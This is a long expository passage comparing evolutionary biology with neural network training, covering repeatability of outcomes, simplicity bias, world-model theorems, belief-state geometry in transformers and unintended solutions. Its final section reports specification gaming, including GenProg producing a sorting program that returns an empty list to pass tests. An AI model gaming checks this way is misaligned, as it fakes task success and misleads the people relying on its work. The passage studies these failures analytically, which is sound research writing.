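Other microbiologists have obtained citrate-eating *E. coli* within weeks. Minnich and Hovde (2025) describe such experiments in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*. When they gave the bacteria citrate as their only food, mutants that could eat it appeared within 12 to 100 generations. They also followed Lenski's procedure but moved the bacteria to fresh flasks weekly instead of daily, and citrate users appeared after one or two transfers. The mutations were of the same kind as in Lenski's flask, with extra copies of the transporter gene and then a rearrangement that switched it on.

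They argue that the daily routine caused the delay. Extra gene copies arise often but are easily lost, and selection works for and against them at different times of the day, so they rarely last long enough for the rearrangement to happen. Roth and Maisnier-Patin (2016), in *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*, also propose this kind of intermittent selection as an alternative to contingency.

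Minnich and Hovde add that Lenski's choice of strain was unlucky, because his *E. coli* B has a broken copy of a gene that helps cells recover a by-product they lose while importing citrate. The K-12 strain used in the fast experiments has a working copy. They estimate that about one in 10^14 cells of Lenski's strain would acquire both necessary mutations. The population had produced roughly that many cells by generation 33,000, so on their account no earlier genetic change was needed to make those mutations possible or more likely.

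Minnich and Hovde report that Lenski and others reply that experiments with citrate as the only food or with delayed transfers are irrelevant to how the trait arose in the long-term experiment. The reply seems right about the timing, because leaving cells for a week with little to eat except citrate changes the selection criterion, and the transporter gave the ancestor an advantage of only about 1% under the daily routine. The estimate of one in 10^14 also treats the odds as constant, so it doesn't explain why later strains succeeded more often in the replays, or why the transporter harmed so many of the intermediate strains.

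The critics do show that *E. coli* can readily evolve citrate use under strong selection, so its rarity in Lenski's flasks was due to those conditions and that strain. They also predict that all twelve populations would probably have evolved it quickly if Lenski had started with K-12. If so, the outcome depended on which strain he chose, which makes it contingent in Gould's looser sense.

Conway Morris accepts that the contingency in the citrate result is real but calls it "of only parochial relevance". Most other microorganisms can use citrate, and some *E. coli* in nature do so with transporter genes acquired on small loops of DNA. His point holds for microbes as a whole, but it is little help in predicting what will grow in one particular flask.

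Outcomes can also depend on earlier steps and still repeat, because if the first step is nearly certain, a second step that depends on it can be predictable too. Zion, Katz and Hershberg (2024), in *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion*, gave five populations one supply of food in 2015 and nothing afterwards, so the cells have lived on the remains of dead ones. In strains without unusually high mutation rates, about 88% of the mutations over six years fell in places that had mutated in at least two populations, although those places make up only about 6% of the genome. In all five populations, the same mutation founded a lineage early on, and that lineage had fallen below detection by day 127. Yet for about a third of the repeatedly mutated places, a mutation there was statistically associated with one elsewhere, and usually one of the two consistently came first.

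### Repeated evolution in the wild

Conditions outside a laboratory vary, which could make repeats less likely to agree. In *Evolution repeats itself in replicate long-term studies in the wild* (2024), Nosil, de Carvalho and colleagues followed ten populations of a North American stick insect for at least ten years each. These populations are part of a record that covers 48,349 insects over 30 years. The populations live kilometres apart, and an insect typically moves about 12 metres in its life, so each population is practically a separate run. Some of the insects are plain green, which hides them on broad leaves, and others have a white stripe that hides them on needle-like leaves.

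In all ten populations, a rise in the share of striped insects one year tended to precede a fall the next. This is probably because birds learn to look for whichever kind is common, which gives the rarer kind an advantage. Random ups and downs around a stable average would produce a similar pattern, but a field experiment confirmed that rare types do better. The average share of striped insects differed between populations, and the mix of host plants explained about 93% of the differences in the share to which selection should return each population.

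So a forecaster could have predicted the direction of change in a new population from the changes in the others, and its average from the plants it lives on. Both predictions are about two patterns that already existed. Nosil and colleagues found that the patterns involve several large rearrangements of DNA, and conclude that over longer periods evolution also depends on which mutations arise. Their study therefore supports Conway Morris on short-term selection among existing variants, but it doesn't test whether a stripe would evolve again if no insect had one.

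### Why a complex trait might leave fewer solutions

When two lineages do evolve the same trait, their genes may or may not produce it in the same way. Jiang, Pennell and Sallan (2026), in *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence*, offer a rule for when they will. In their model, a set of regulatory genes controls a new body part, and each feature of the body part depends on a weighted sum of how active those genes are:

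C × X = z

X lists the activity of each gene, C holds the effect of each gene on each feature, and z lists the features that selection favours. Suppose there are two genes, and selection requires only that their activities add up to 10. One lineage can evolve activities of 6 and 4, and another 1 and 9. If selection also requires the first gene's activity to exceed the second's by 2, the only solution is 6 and 4. Each additional independent requirement narrows the possible solutions, and when there are as many independent requirements as genes, at most one solution remains.

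Jiang and colleagues simulated 20 lineages with 50 regulatory genes each. When the lineages began with different gene activity, those selected for more complex traits generally ended up more alike. When all the lineages shared an ancestor, the differences between them were largest for traits of intermediate complexity. Lineages selected for simple traits still resembled each other because they had changed little from the ancestor, while those selected for very complex traits had changed a lot, but toward a similar state.

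The result may help explain why animals as distantly related as insects and vertebrates use related genes to build their eyes. Biologists usually attribute this to a simpler structure in a shared ancestor. However, the evidence comes entirely from simulations, and it weakens when the model is more flexible. Lineages with complex traits diverged more when Jiang and colleagues let the effects in C evolve too. In the model, lineages selected for complex traits also ended up less well adapted, so some might never reach the solution they supposedly share.

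### Networks that differ only by seed

Researchers can repeat a training run hundreds of times if the network is small. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They varied the number of layers and the number of attention heads per layer, and used 200 seeds for each network size.

At many sizes, the runs either added the longer numbers fairly well or mostly failed, with few in between. The split remained when the researchers measured the loss on the worst-predicted digit instead of counting fully correct answers, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't fully explain it.

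An average over such runs can hide what any one network does:

average accuracy = share of runs that succeed × their accuracy + share that fail × their accuracy

Suppose successful runs score 80% and failed runs score zero. If larger networks raise the share of successful runs from 45% to 55%, the average score rises only from 36% to 44%, but the most common score jumps from zero to 80%. A researcher who trains one network of each size is more likely to see that jump than any other combination of scores, even though the chance of success rose by only 10 percentage points.

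Chance also affects the network size at which the leap appears. If 20%, 50% and 80% of runs succeed at a small, a medium and a large size, a researcher who trains one network at each size has a 20% chance of seeing the first success at the small size, 40% at the medium and 32% at the large, and an 8% chance of seeing no success. Three researchers could therefore each describe their own networks correctly and still report three different threshold sizes for the same ability.

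Zhao and colleagues found a real minimum. One-layer networks, however wide, added numbers perfectly at the lengths they had trained on but never learned to add longer ones. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, or at two heads per layer when the researchers varied the width, but success became the most common result only in larger networks. "Threshold size" can therefore mean the smallest size at which any run succeeds or the size at which most runs do, and someone who trains one network per size can't reliably find either.

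If 30% of training runs at some size produce an ability, a developer who trains five networks has an 83% chance that at least one will have it. Training those five may cost less than training a single larger network. The same calculation matters to someone who wants to rule out a dangerous ability, because one network that lacks it is little evidence that a network trained from another seed will lack it too.

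On a separate counting task, average accuracy fell as networks grew over part of the size range. The successful runs kept improving, but they made up a smaller share of the total.

The evidence from large models is less direct. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, a family of language models, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and resumed training with 80 different seeds on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, runs of the model with 0.5 billion weights split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at or above 25%, the score for guessing. With the same mixture, all runs of a model with 1.5 billion weights scored around 25% or higher. The two groups differed mostly in whether the model answered in the multiple-choice format at all. The runs also shared all the layers that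 weren't replaced, so they understate or misrepresent the variation between models trained from scratch. Nobody has published hundreds of full training runs of a large model, which could show how much the results vary.

Even so, runs that score alike on one measure can differ on another. Across the 80 seeds of the Qwen runs, training loss formed a single smooth cluster, while loss on MMLU questions split. Comparing only the training losses would have suggested that the runs were interchangeable. Similarly, in Lenski-style experiments, populations with similar fitness in their own environment commonly differ more in others, according to the 2018 review by Blount and colleagues.

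### Whether different runs learn the same things inside

A test of English grammar comes closer to showing the mechanism. To turn "The dog that can swim will bark" into a question, a speaker moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front and gets "Will the dog that can swim bark?" A simpler rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first and gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" Zhao and colleagues trained networks on questions that fitted both rules, along with other sentences that could favour either one. They then tested the networks on sentences for which the two rules produce different questions.

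With three layers, most of the 80 networks scored around 70%, so they applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100% because they had learned the proper rule, but some scored zero because they had learned the crude one. The larger networks were each more consistent but differed more from one another. Giving them more sentences that favoured the proper rule raised the share of networks that learned it, but the networks still split between the two rules even when no sentences favoured the crude one.

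Gatmiry and colleagues' sorting networks also learned one of two mechanisms by chance, but a small change in the size of the starting weights made them all use the same one. Zhao and colleagues cite research from 2023 and 2025 in which runs fell into groups by the shortcuts they had learned. In these tasks, each run seems to arrive by chance at one of a few types of solution, and the experimenter can sometimes change the odds so that only one type occurs.

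Two networks that follow the same rule may still differ inside. A feature is an internal pattern that responds to some property of the input, such as whether a word is an auxiliary verb. To check for shared features, researchers have to show both networks the same inputs and look for parts that respond alike, or switch parts off and compare the effects. Comparing weights one at a time doesn't work, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves every output unchanged. A layer of ten neurons has about 3.6 million equivalent arrangements.

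Gatmiry and colleagues did the latter for whole layers, and the grammar test compares outward behaviour. Neither result shows whether individual features match. Networks with opposite grammar rules might both have a feature for auxiliary verbs but use it differently, and networks with the same rule might detect auxiliaries in different ways.

Jiang and colleagues' model suggests that demanding tasks may leave less room for different features than easy tasks do. But training adjusts all of a network's connections, so it most closely resembles the version of the model in which the genes' effects could evolve, and in that version the tendency toward a single solution was weaker.

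### Stating what is supposed to repeat

Anyone who claims that a search would give the same result again should say whether they mean the score, a named ability, the mechanism or the exact parts. Agreement between runs usually decreases in that order. Lenski's populations, for example, matched closely in fitness and often in which genes changed, but hardly ever in the exact mutation. Citrate use is an exception, because that ability was rarer across the populations than changes to the same genes. Zion and colleagues' starving bacteria are an exception in the other direction, because the exact same mutation appeared in all five populations.

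The level determines what evidence the claim needs. A handful of runs can support a forecast that the next network will reach about the same loss. A forecast that it will add 40-digit numbers should include a probability, and estimating that probability takes many seeds at that network size. Claiming that it will do so with the same internal parts requires comparing the insides of several successful networks. The claim should also state the starting point, because Blount and colleagues found in their 2018 review that closely related populations tend to evolve alike and that differences become more likely the longer they have evolved separately.

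## Working out the mechanism before the system exists

Repeated runs of a search show which mechanism it tends to find. To predict the mechanism before the first run, a forecaster needs some other reason to expect it. Researchers have looked for such reasons in the mutations available to a population, the makeup of the search space, the demands of the task and the source of the training data.

### Counting the ways a pathway can break

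When *Pseudomonas* bacteria grow in unshaken broth, oxygen is plentiful only at the surface. Mutants that stick to each other or to the container wall can form a mat there, called a biofilm, and most need only one mutation to do so. Biologists call these mutants wrinkly spreaders because their colonies look wrinkled on a plate.

Wrinkly spreaders make too much of a small molecule, c-di-GMP, which signals cells to produce sticky substances and swim less. A *Pseudomonas* species has 30 to 40 probable enzymes for making it. Most of these become overactive only through rare, specific mutations, either in the enzyme or in its promoter, the stretch of DNA that controls how much of it the cell makes. But a few are normally inhibited by another protein, and many different mutations can disable that protein. So if all wrinkly spreaders were about equally fit, most should have a mutation that disables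 one of these inhibiting proteins.

In the Wsp pathway, the enzyme is WspR and the brake is WspF. WspF interacts with two other proteins, WspA and WspE, so damage to any of the three can leave WspR active.

In *P. fluorescens*, Wsp and two similar pathways, Aws and Mws, account for about 99% of wrinkly spreaders. Biologists built a mathematical model of how the parts of these pathways regulate each other. In 2021 they published eight forecasts for five other species, based on the model and on experiments with *P. fluorescens* and a relative. In *Extending evolutionary forecasts across bacterial species* (2024), Pentz, Biswas and colleagues tested the forecasts on two of the five. *P. syringae* has the genes for Wsp and Mws but not Aws, and *P. savastanoi* has only the genes for Wsp. The 2021 forecast was that Wsp would be the most common route in both, followed by Mws in *P. syringae*.

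They left 100 populations of *P. syringae* and 90 of *P. savastanoi* unshaken for a week, starting each from about 1,000 cells. They picked one wrinkled colony from each population where they found any, getting 32 mutants of the first species and 37 of the second. The pathway forecast was correct for 30 of the 32 and 34 of the 37. The other five mutants had mutations in the promoters of other enzymes, which the group had predicted would be the next most common kind.

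This is far better than choosing among 35 enzymes at random, but only as good as assuming that the new species would use the same pathways as the old ones, except any the new species lack. Unlike that assumption, the model provides a reason, so a biologist could also apply it to a species with a braked pathway that nobody has studied.

The model was less successful at predicting which genes would mutate. It predicted that most Wsp mutations would fall in *wspA*, *wspE* and *wspF*. Across the two species, Pentz and colleagues found about 30 in *wspA* and 25 in *wspE* but none in *wspF*. The absence was surprising because *wspF* encodes the brake, and any mutation that disables it should produce a wrinkly spreader.

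To find out why, they deleted part of *wspF* in both species. The resulting mutants could spread through a population of ordinary cells, but they did worse than the most common *wspA* mutant when the two started in equal numbers. They also swam nearly as well as ordinary cells and did not form thick biofilms. Mutants without a working *wspF* probably arose during the experiment but lost to better ones before anyone took a sample. In *P. fluorescens*, by contrast, *wspF* mutants are common. Mutations in *wspA* arise often there, but biologists don't find them after evolution because those mutants compete poorly.

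The model estimates how often each kind of mutant should arise, but not how well each will compete. Knowing their fitness would not have been enough to predict which mutants evolved either. Pentz and colleagues built a *P. syringae* mutant with a change in a different enzyme, and it beat the common *wspA* mutant although no population had evolved it. One particular deletion in *wspA* accounted for 16% of the mutants in both species, even though it was no fitter than rarer ones. This is probably because copying errors are unusually frequent at that spot, which a diagram of the pathway would not show.

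One of the eight forecasts did allow for differences in fitness. It was that mutations would be concentrated in whichever of the predicted genes gave the greatest advantage. The forecast was correct, but it did not specify which gene that would be, and checking it required building the missing mutants and measuring how they competed.

The group had also predicted that the biofilms would be held together by cellulose in *P. syringae* and by a sugar chain called Psl in *P. savastanoi*. The *P. syringae* mutants did overproduce cellulose, but the *P. savastanoi* mutants overproduced alginate instead. Deleting the genes for these substances did not lower fitness in either species, so either the substances contribute little or something else can replace them. In *P. syringae* mutants without cellulose, a protein-digesting enzyme delayed the biofilm, but the biofilm had still formed after three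 days.

### Measuring how much of the search space gives each outcome

The *Pseudomonas* forecasts depended on detailed knowledge of one pathway. A forecaster who knows less can still ask which outcomes the largest share of possible genomes would produce. Suppose a genome has 100 letters, with four possibilities for each. If a structure requires particular letters at 20 positions and the other 80 can be anything, a random genome will produce it with probability 4^−20. A structure that requires particular letters at 30 positions has probability 4^−30, about a million times lower. Symmetric and repetitive structures tend to need fewer instructions, because one instruction can be reused for every repeat.

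This is the idea behind simplicity bias, the tendency of random draws to give simple outcomes far more often than complex ones. Dingle, Camargo and Louis expressed it as a general bound in 2018:

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) − b)

P(x) is the probability that a random draw from the search space gives the outcome x. K(x) is the complexity of x, the length in bits of its shortest complete description. No procedure can calculate K(x) exactly for every x, so researchers estimate it, for instance by measuring how far a description of x can be compressed. The constants a and b depend on how genomes or weights translate into outcomes, but not on x. If a is 1 and b is 0, an outcome with 10 bits of complexity has a probability of at most about 1 in 1,000, and one with 30 bits has a probability of at most about 1 in a billion.

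The bound is only an upper limit. It implies that complex outcomes must be rare, but a simple outcome can be rare too.

Johnston and colleagues (2022) applied this reasoning to evolution in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*. They found that simple outcomes were much more common than complex ones in protein clusters, folded RNA shapes and a model of a gene network. In one simulation, selection rewarded only the number of pieces in a structure, so a symmetric shape had no advantage over an irregular one of the same size, but symmetric shapes still evolved far more often. In real proteins symmetry may also be useful, so we can't tell from its frequency alone how much of it is due to the search space. A population also searches near its ancestors rather than drawing genomes at random, so the bound only roughly predicts what it will reach.

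Drawing random weights for a neural network corresponds to drawing a random genome. If all 2^128 possible rules for turning seven yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer were equally likely, a researcher would practically never draw the same one twice. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis reported in 2019 that random networks produce some simple rules again and again, broadly as the bound predicts.

However, this bias depends on how the network is built. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave random weights to networks of many designs, fed each a regular grid of inputs and measured how complex the resulting pattern of outputs was. Their measures included how well the pattern compressed and how rapidly it varied from point to point.

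The result depended mostly on the activation function, the function that each layer applies to its sums. With the popular ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, virtually all the random networks gave simple patterns, whatever their depth or weight size. With sine or tanh functions, complexity rose steeply with both depth and weight size. Residual connections, which let signals bypass a layer, made the patterns simpler. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, prevented large weights from making the patterns more complex. Multiplying signals together made the patterns more complex, and network width had no effect.

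Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for simple patterns, meaning ones that vary slowly. With random weights, its output looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but they found it practically useless because it lacked that preference. Across architectures, the complexity of a network's output with random weights correlated strongly with its complexity after training, so someone choosing an architecture can predict roughly how complex a function it will learn.

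That is much less than predicting a mechanism. Teney and colleagues note that their measures miss distinctive patterns left by different activation functions, and that matching the complexity of the task is hardly enough for a network to work well on new data. Two networks can also give the same answers by different methods, as the one-layer and two-layer sorting networks did, and a bound on outcomes doesn't show which method a network will use. Random draws are also an imperfect guide to training, as the guess-and-check experiments showed.

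### Proving what a successful agent must contain

If every system that does a task well must have a particular structure, a forecaster can predict that structure without knowing how the search works. In 2021 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed looking for what he called selection theorems, which show that the systems selection favours across some broad class of environments will have a certain kind of internal structure.

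One candidate structure is a world model, an internal account of what each action is likely to lead to. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour does not need one, because a machine can keep checking the world instead. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to pursue a wide enough range of long goals must learn one.

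They assume an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can always observe the current state and reach any state from any other. The probability that a given action leads from one state to another never changes. These probabilities make up the world model, which an outsider has to recover from the agent's behaviour alone.

The agent receives a goal and follows a fixed rule for choosing its next action. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For each of these goals, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ = 0.1 means at least 90% of the best. If the true probability of some transition is P, the outsider can estimate it with an error of at most:

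√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the estimate will be within 0.24 of the true value for an agent that can handle goals of 11 steps, and within 0.07 for one that can handle goals of 101 steps.

The proof works by offering the agent a series of choices. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 30% of the time. The agent can press a green button and then try to have the door open at most k times in 100 pulls, or press a red button and try to have it open more than k times. It can't influence the lever, so it should choose the more likely result, which means pressing red if k is 10 and green if k is 50. A perfect agent switches from red to green at k = 30. Someone who offers the choice for every k and watches only the first button press can therefore work out that the lever succeeds about 30% of the time.

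An imperfect agent may switch somewhat early or late, because a wrong choice makes little difference when both results are almost equally likely. With more pulls, the range of k where this happens is a smaller share of the total, so longer goals allow a better estimate.

The error can still be large compared with the probability of a rare event. If something happens once in 1,000 tries, the formula for goals of 101 steps allows an error of nearly five times its true probability, so the agent may know almost nothing about it. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a world model, because its behaviour doesn't narrow down the probabilities.

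They tested the recovery procedure in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, which made the worst-case guarantee useless. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank at the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, as long as δ is below one half, and to agents that can't observe the whole state. Another version of the result requires competence on far fewer goals, each with only two alternatives.

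The theorem leaves most of the mechanism undetermined, because it applies to any agent whose behaviour meets the standard. An agent could pass by looking up the right action for every goal in a huge table. The outsider could still recover the probabilities from its choices, although no part of the table would resemble a map or a simulation. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that a world model exists in the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem also doesn't show that any particular training run will produce an agent this competent.

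The goals in the proof are unusual too. An agent might cook, drive and file tax returns well but fail when asked to make a door open no more than 30 times in 100 pulls. Richens and colleagues think competence at other sets of tasks would probably also be enough, but someone would have to show that the tasks a real agent does well form such a set.

### Deriving a network's internal geometry from its data

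The theorem applies whatever the agent learned from, but *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) started from the training data. Someone who knows exactly what process generates the data can calculate what an ideal predictor would have to track, then look for the same quantities inside a trained network. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) notes that several fields arrived at this account of prediction independently, one as early as 1965.

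Shai and colleagues used hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a symbol with each move. One of their examples repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random digit. A reader who joins in the middle has to work out the position in the cycle from the digits alone.

At first, all three positions are equally likely. Suppose the first digit is 1. The fixed 1 always produces a 1, while the random position does so half the time, so the odds are 2 to 1 that this was the fixed 1. The next digit is therefore the random one with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If it is 0, the two possibilities become equally likely, because 2/3 × 1/2 and 1/3 × 1 both equal 1/3.

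The belief state is the set of probabilities for the hidden states, given the symbols seen so far. To update it, an observer multiplies the old probability of each state by the chance that the process emits the new symbol and moves from that state to each next state, adds up the results for each next state, and rescales the totals so that they sum to one.

| Digits seen | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is random | Chance that the next digit is 1 |
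|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last two rows give the same forecast for the next digit. A predictor that treated them as the same would predict that digit equally well but do worse on the one after it. After 0, 1, the digit after next is certainly 0, whereas after 1, 0 it is 1 with probability 3/4. An ideal predictor therefore has to distinguish the two cases, even if it only ever has to predict the next digit.

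Since the three probabilities add up to one, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the hidden state. For another process with three hidden states, called Mess3, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Researchers can calculate this fractal from the process before training a network.

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on symbols from Mess3 and recorded the 64 numbers describing its final layer's activity. They used linear regression to find the two-dimensional projection of those numbers that best matched the belief states, and the fractal appeared. They checked that the regression had not created the fractal. It took shape gradually during training, appeared for inputs left out of the regression, and collapsed to a point when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs.

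However, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that Mess3's belief states and next-symbol probabilities contain the same information, so regression can't show which of them a network represents. Shai and colleagues had also used a process that avoids this problem. It emits two random digits and then a third that depends on whether they match. Many of its 36 belief states give the same forecast for the next digit. Distances between points inside the network closely matched the distances between the corresponding belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but not those between the next-digit forecasts (0.31).

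In this second network, the full geometry appeared only when the researchers combined the activity of all the layers. The theory requires the network to keep the information somewhere, but not in any particular layer or in a form that a linear projection would reveal. Someone has set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solves this task perfectly without the predicted linear geometry. It is therefore an experimental finding that gradient descent produces the geometry, and the theory of ideal prediction can't explain it alone.

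### From representation to mechanism

The belief states describe what a network represents but not how it calculates them. An ideal reader updates its beliefs one symbol at a time, whereas a transformer's attention layer combines all the earlier symbols at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out how the update changes under this restriction. Each earlier symbol makes a separate correction to the starting belief, and the corrections are added together.

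For Mess3, the correction from a symbol n places back should be proportional to (1 − 3x)^n, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other hidden states. If x is 0.15, the factors for the last three places are 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17, so older symbols matter less. If x is greater than 1/3, 1 − 3x is negative, so the corrections alternate in sign. One attention head shouldn't be able to produce this pattern, because its weights can't be negative, but two heads that push in opposite directions should. As expected, trained networks with one head learned an incomplete geometry and predicted worse, while those with two heads produced the alternating pattern.

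Piotrowski and colleagues first noticed in trained networks that attention decayed in this way and then assumed that it followed the formula, so they did not predict the basic pattern. The relationships they derived from that assumption, including the need for a second head, are a better test. The formula fits best when the symbols are moderately informative about the hidden states, and it describes only the attention step of a one-layer network. They say it remains unclear why gradient descent arrives at these circuits.

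In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested two hypotheses about how a network tracks several independent processes. They ran five processes at once and gave each combination of outputs a single symbol, so nothing in the data showed that there were five. The network could track every combination of hidden states together, which takes 3^5, or 243, numbers. These vary in 242 dimensions because they have to add up to a fixed total. Or the network could track each process separately in two dimensions, for a total of 10.

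When the processes are independent, tracking them separately predicts as well as tracking them jointly, so the theory of ideal prediction allows either. The researchers counted how many dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activity. Joint tracking should need 135 and separate tracking 10, and the trained network settled at about 10. Larger networks with ample room for all 242 dimensions of joint tracking gave similar results. Even when the processes were not independent and tracking them separately made predictions worse, networks began by tracking them separately and added dimensions only gradually.

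### Belief states in language models

The process that generates the training text of large language models is unknown, so Balcells and colleagues put sequences from known processes in the prompt. They gave six openly available language models sequences of 20,000 symbols generated by 40 hidden Markov models, most of them designed for the study. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 symbols and then levelled off. From then on, linear regression could recover the belief states from the language models' internal activity, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

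They then changed that activity at the last ten positions to match the belief state for a different sequence. The models' predictions shifted toward those the new belief state implied, whereas inserting a random belief state had no such effect.

These results come from processes that Balcells and colleagues chose partly because the language models predicted them well. For most of them, the largest model's output was about as accurate as a rule that uses only the last three to five symbols. The regression also recovered a surprising amount of belief information when the input had almost no long-range structure, although it usually recovered more from the full process. Because belief states determine the next-symbol probabilities, the inserted states may have had their effect only through those probabilities.

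Performance was weaker in text that resembles ordinary writing. Jerpelea (2026, *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*) had a language model write while a hidden variable shifted its internal activity in one of eight directions. The variable moved around a ring of eight states, staying in each for about 20 tokens. A small transformer trained from scratch on the text only partly tracked the correct belief about the variable, with an R² of 0.49.

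A comparison network scored 0.41 on the same text after training on text in which the variable jumped between the eight states in no particular order. Most of the first network's 0.49 therefore came from recognizing the states, and only the remaining 0.08 reflects knowledge of how they follow each other. The internal arrangement of the states gave clearer evidence of this knowledge. Jerpelea compared all 2,520 ways of ordering eight states around a ring, and the true order fitted the first network's activity best but did not stand out in the comparison network.

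Searching an existing language model for such structures without knowing the process is harder still. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for groups of features that form triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. Features can also form these shapes without representing a mixture of beliefs, if each covers a different range of one quantity. Only one group passed both a prediction test and a test in which the researchers changed its activity.

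### How much each method had to know

The four methods required different kinds of knowledge before the search, which limits where anyone can use them.

| Method | Needed beforehand | What it could predict | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling the routes open to selection (Pentz and colleagues) | How the pathway works, which genes each species has, results from related species | Which pathway mutates | Which gene, because fitness and mutation rates vary between species |
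| Simplicity bias (Johnston and colleagues, Teney and colleagues) | How genomes or weights translate into outcomes | Roughly how complex the outcome is | Which simple outcome appears, and how it works |
| Selection theorem (Richens and colleagues) | The type of environment and how competent the agent is | What information the agent's behaviour must contain | Where the agent holds it, in what form and whether it plans with it |
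| Belief states (Shai and colleagues, Piotrowski and colleagues) | The exact process that generates the data, and the architecture if predicting attention | The layout of internal activity and, in a small network, part of the calculation | Which layer holds the information, and what happens with real text |

The selection theorem requires no knowledge of the search or the architecture, but it predicts the least about the system's internals. A developer can use it, at least as a rough argument, for an agent whose training data are secret. The belief-state predictions are far more detailed, which was possible because the experimenters wrote the data source themselves.

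The *Pseudomonas* forecasts are the only ones in the table that named parts of a natural mechanism and were then tested in a new experiment. They relied on earlier evolution experiments in related species, so they are partly forecasts from repetition. A developer could do something similar by studying the mechanisms of small networks and predicting those of a larger one. They would face the same difficulty as Pentz and colleagues if the relative merits of two mechanisms changed with size.

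Extending the belief-state method to everyday language would require a description of the process that generates that language. Jerpelea remarks that anyone who could write such a description would not need a language model.

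## Looking for traits nobody selected for

Most of the forecasts so far concerned something someone had already decided to measure. Selection also produces traits nobody had listed, for two main reasons. It may satisfy the criterion in a way the experimenter didn't intend, or it may do what the experimenter wanted and also change something linked to it. A forecaster can look for unintended solutions by studying the criterion, but to find linked traits they need to know which traits tend to change together.

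### Criteria that allow more than people meant

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who use digital evolution, in which a computer copies programs or simulated creatures with random changes and usually favours the ones that score best. In the early 1990s, for example, Karl Sims tried to evolve creatures made of blocks that could move over land. He scored each creature on its average ground speed over a simulated life of ten seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like wriggling, but he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them somersaulting to travel further. To prevent this, he had to let each creature settle before scoring began.

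Petr Krcah had similar trouble when he tried to evolve jumping. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how high the block that started lowest rose off the ground, and some creatures evolved into long poles with heavy heads. They kicked off, toppled head first and swung their foot into the air. Their scores were nearly ten times better, but they still weren't jumping.

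GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving them, and it selects programs by the number of tests they pass. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory gave it a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers that could be out of order. A test that the output had the same numbers as the input would have ruled this out.

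In a third experiment, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted neural networks to evolve the ability to learn which objects were safe to eat. They selected networks for eating food and avoiding poison, and changed which objects were poisonous in every generation so that the networks couldn't inherit the answer. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they could sense. Food and poison had always alternated, so a network could succeed by eating every other object. This stopped working once the researchers randomized the order.

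Someone could have looked for these solutions beforehand by asking what the easiest way to get a high score was. Lehman and colleagues note that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the intended task. But they warn about hindsight bias, which makes a loophole look obvious once someone has pointed it out. Krcah knew about the towers when he wrote his second criterion, and that criterion still had a loophole.

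A forecaster can't use the collection to estimate how often such surprises happen. Lehman and colleagues asked on mailing lists for anecdotes, received 90 and published 32. People had no reason to send in experiments that went as planned. If the 90 surprises came from 1,000 experiments, the rate would be 9%, but if they came from 100,000, it would be 0.09%.

### Traits that change together

Biologists call a change in an unselected trait a correlated response when it comes with selection on another trait. In 1979 Russell Lande extended the breeder's equation to several traits at once:

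response = Gβ

β lists how strongly selection acts directly on each trait. G is a table of genetic variances and covariances. A covariance describes how far the genes that raise one trait tend to raise another. Two traits can covary because the same genes affect both, or because offspring tend to inherit the genes for both together.

Suppose two traits each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.5. A breeder selects on the first trait with a strength of 0.4 and ignores the second:

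response of trait 1 = 1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4

response of trait 2 = 0.5 × 0.4 + 1 × 0 = 0.2

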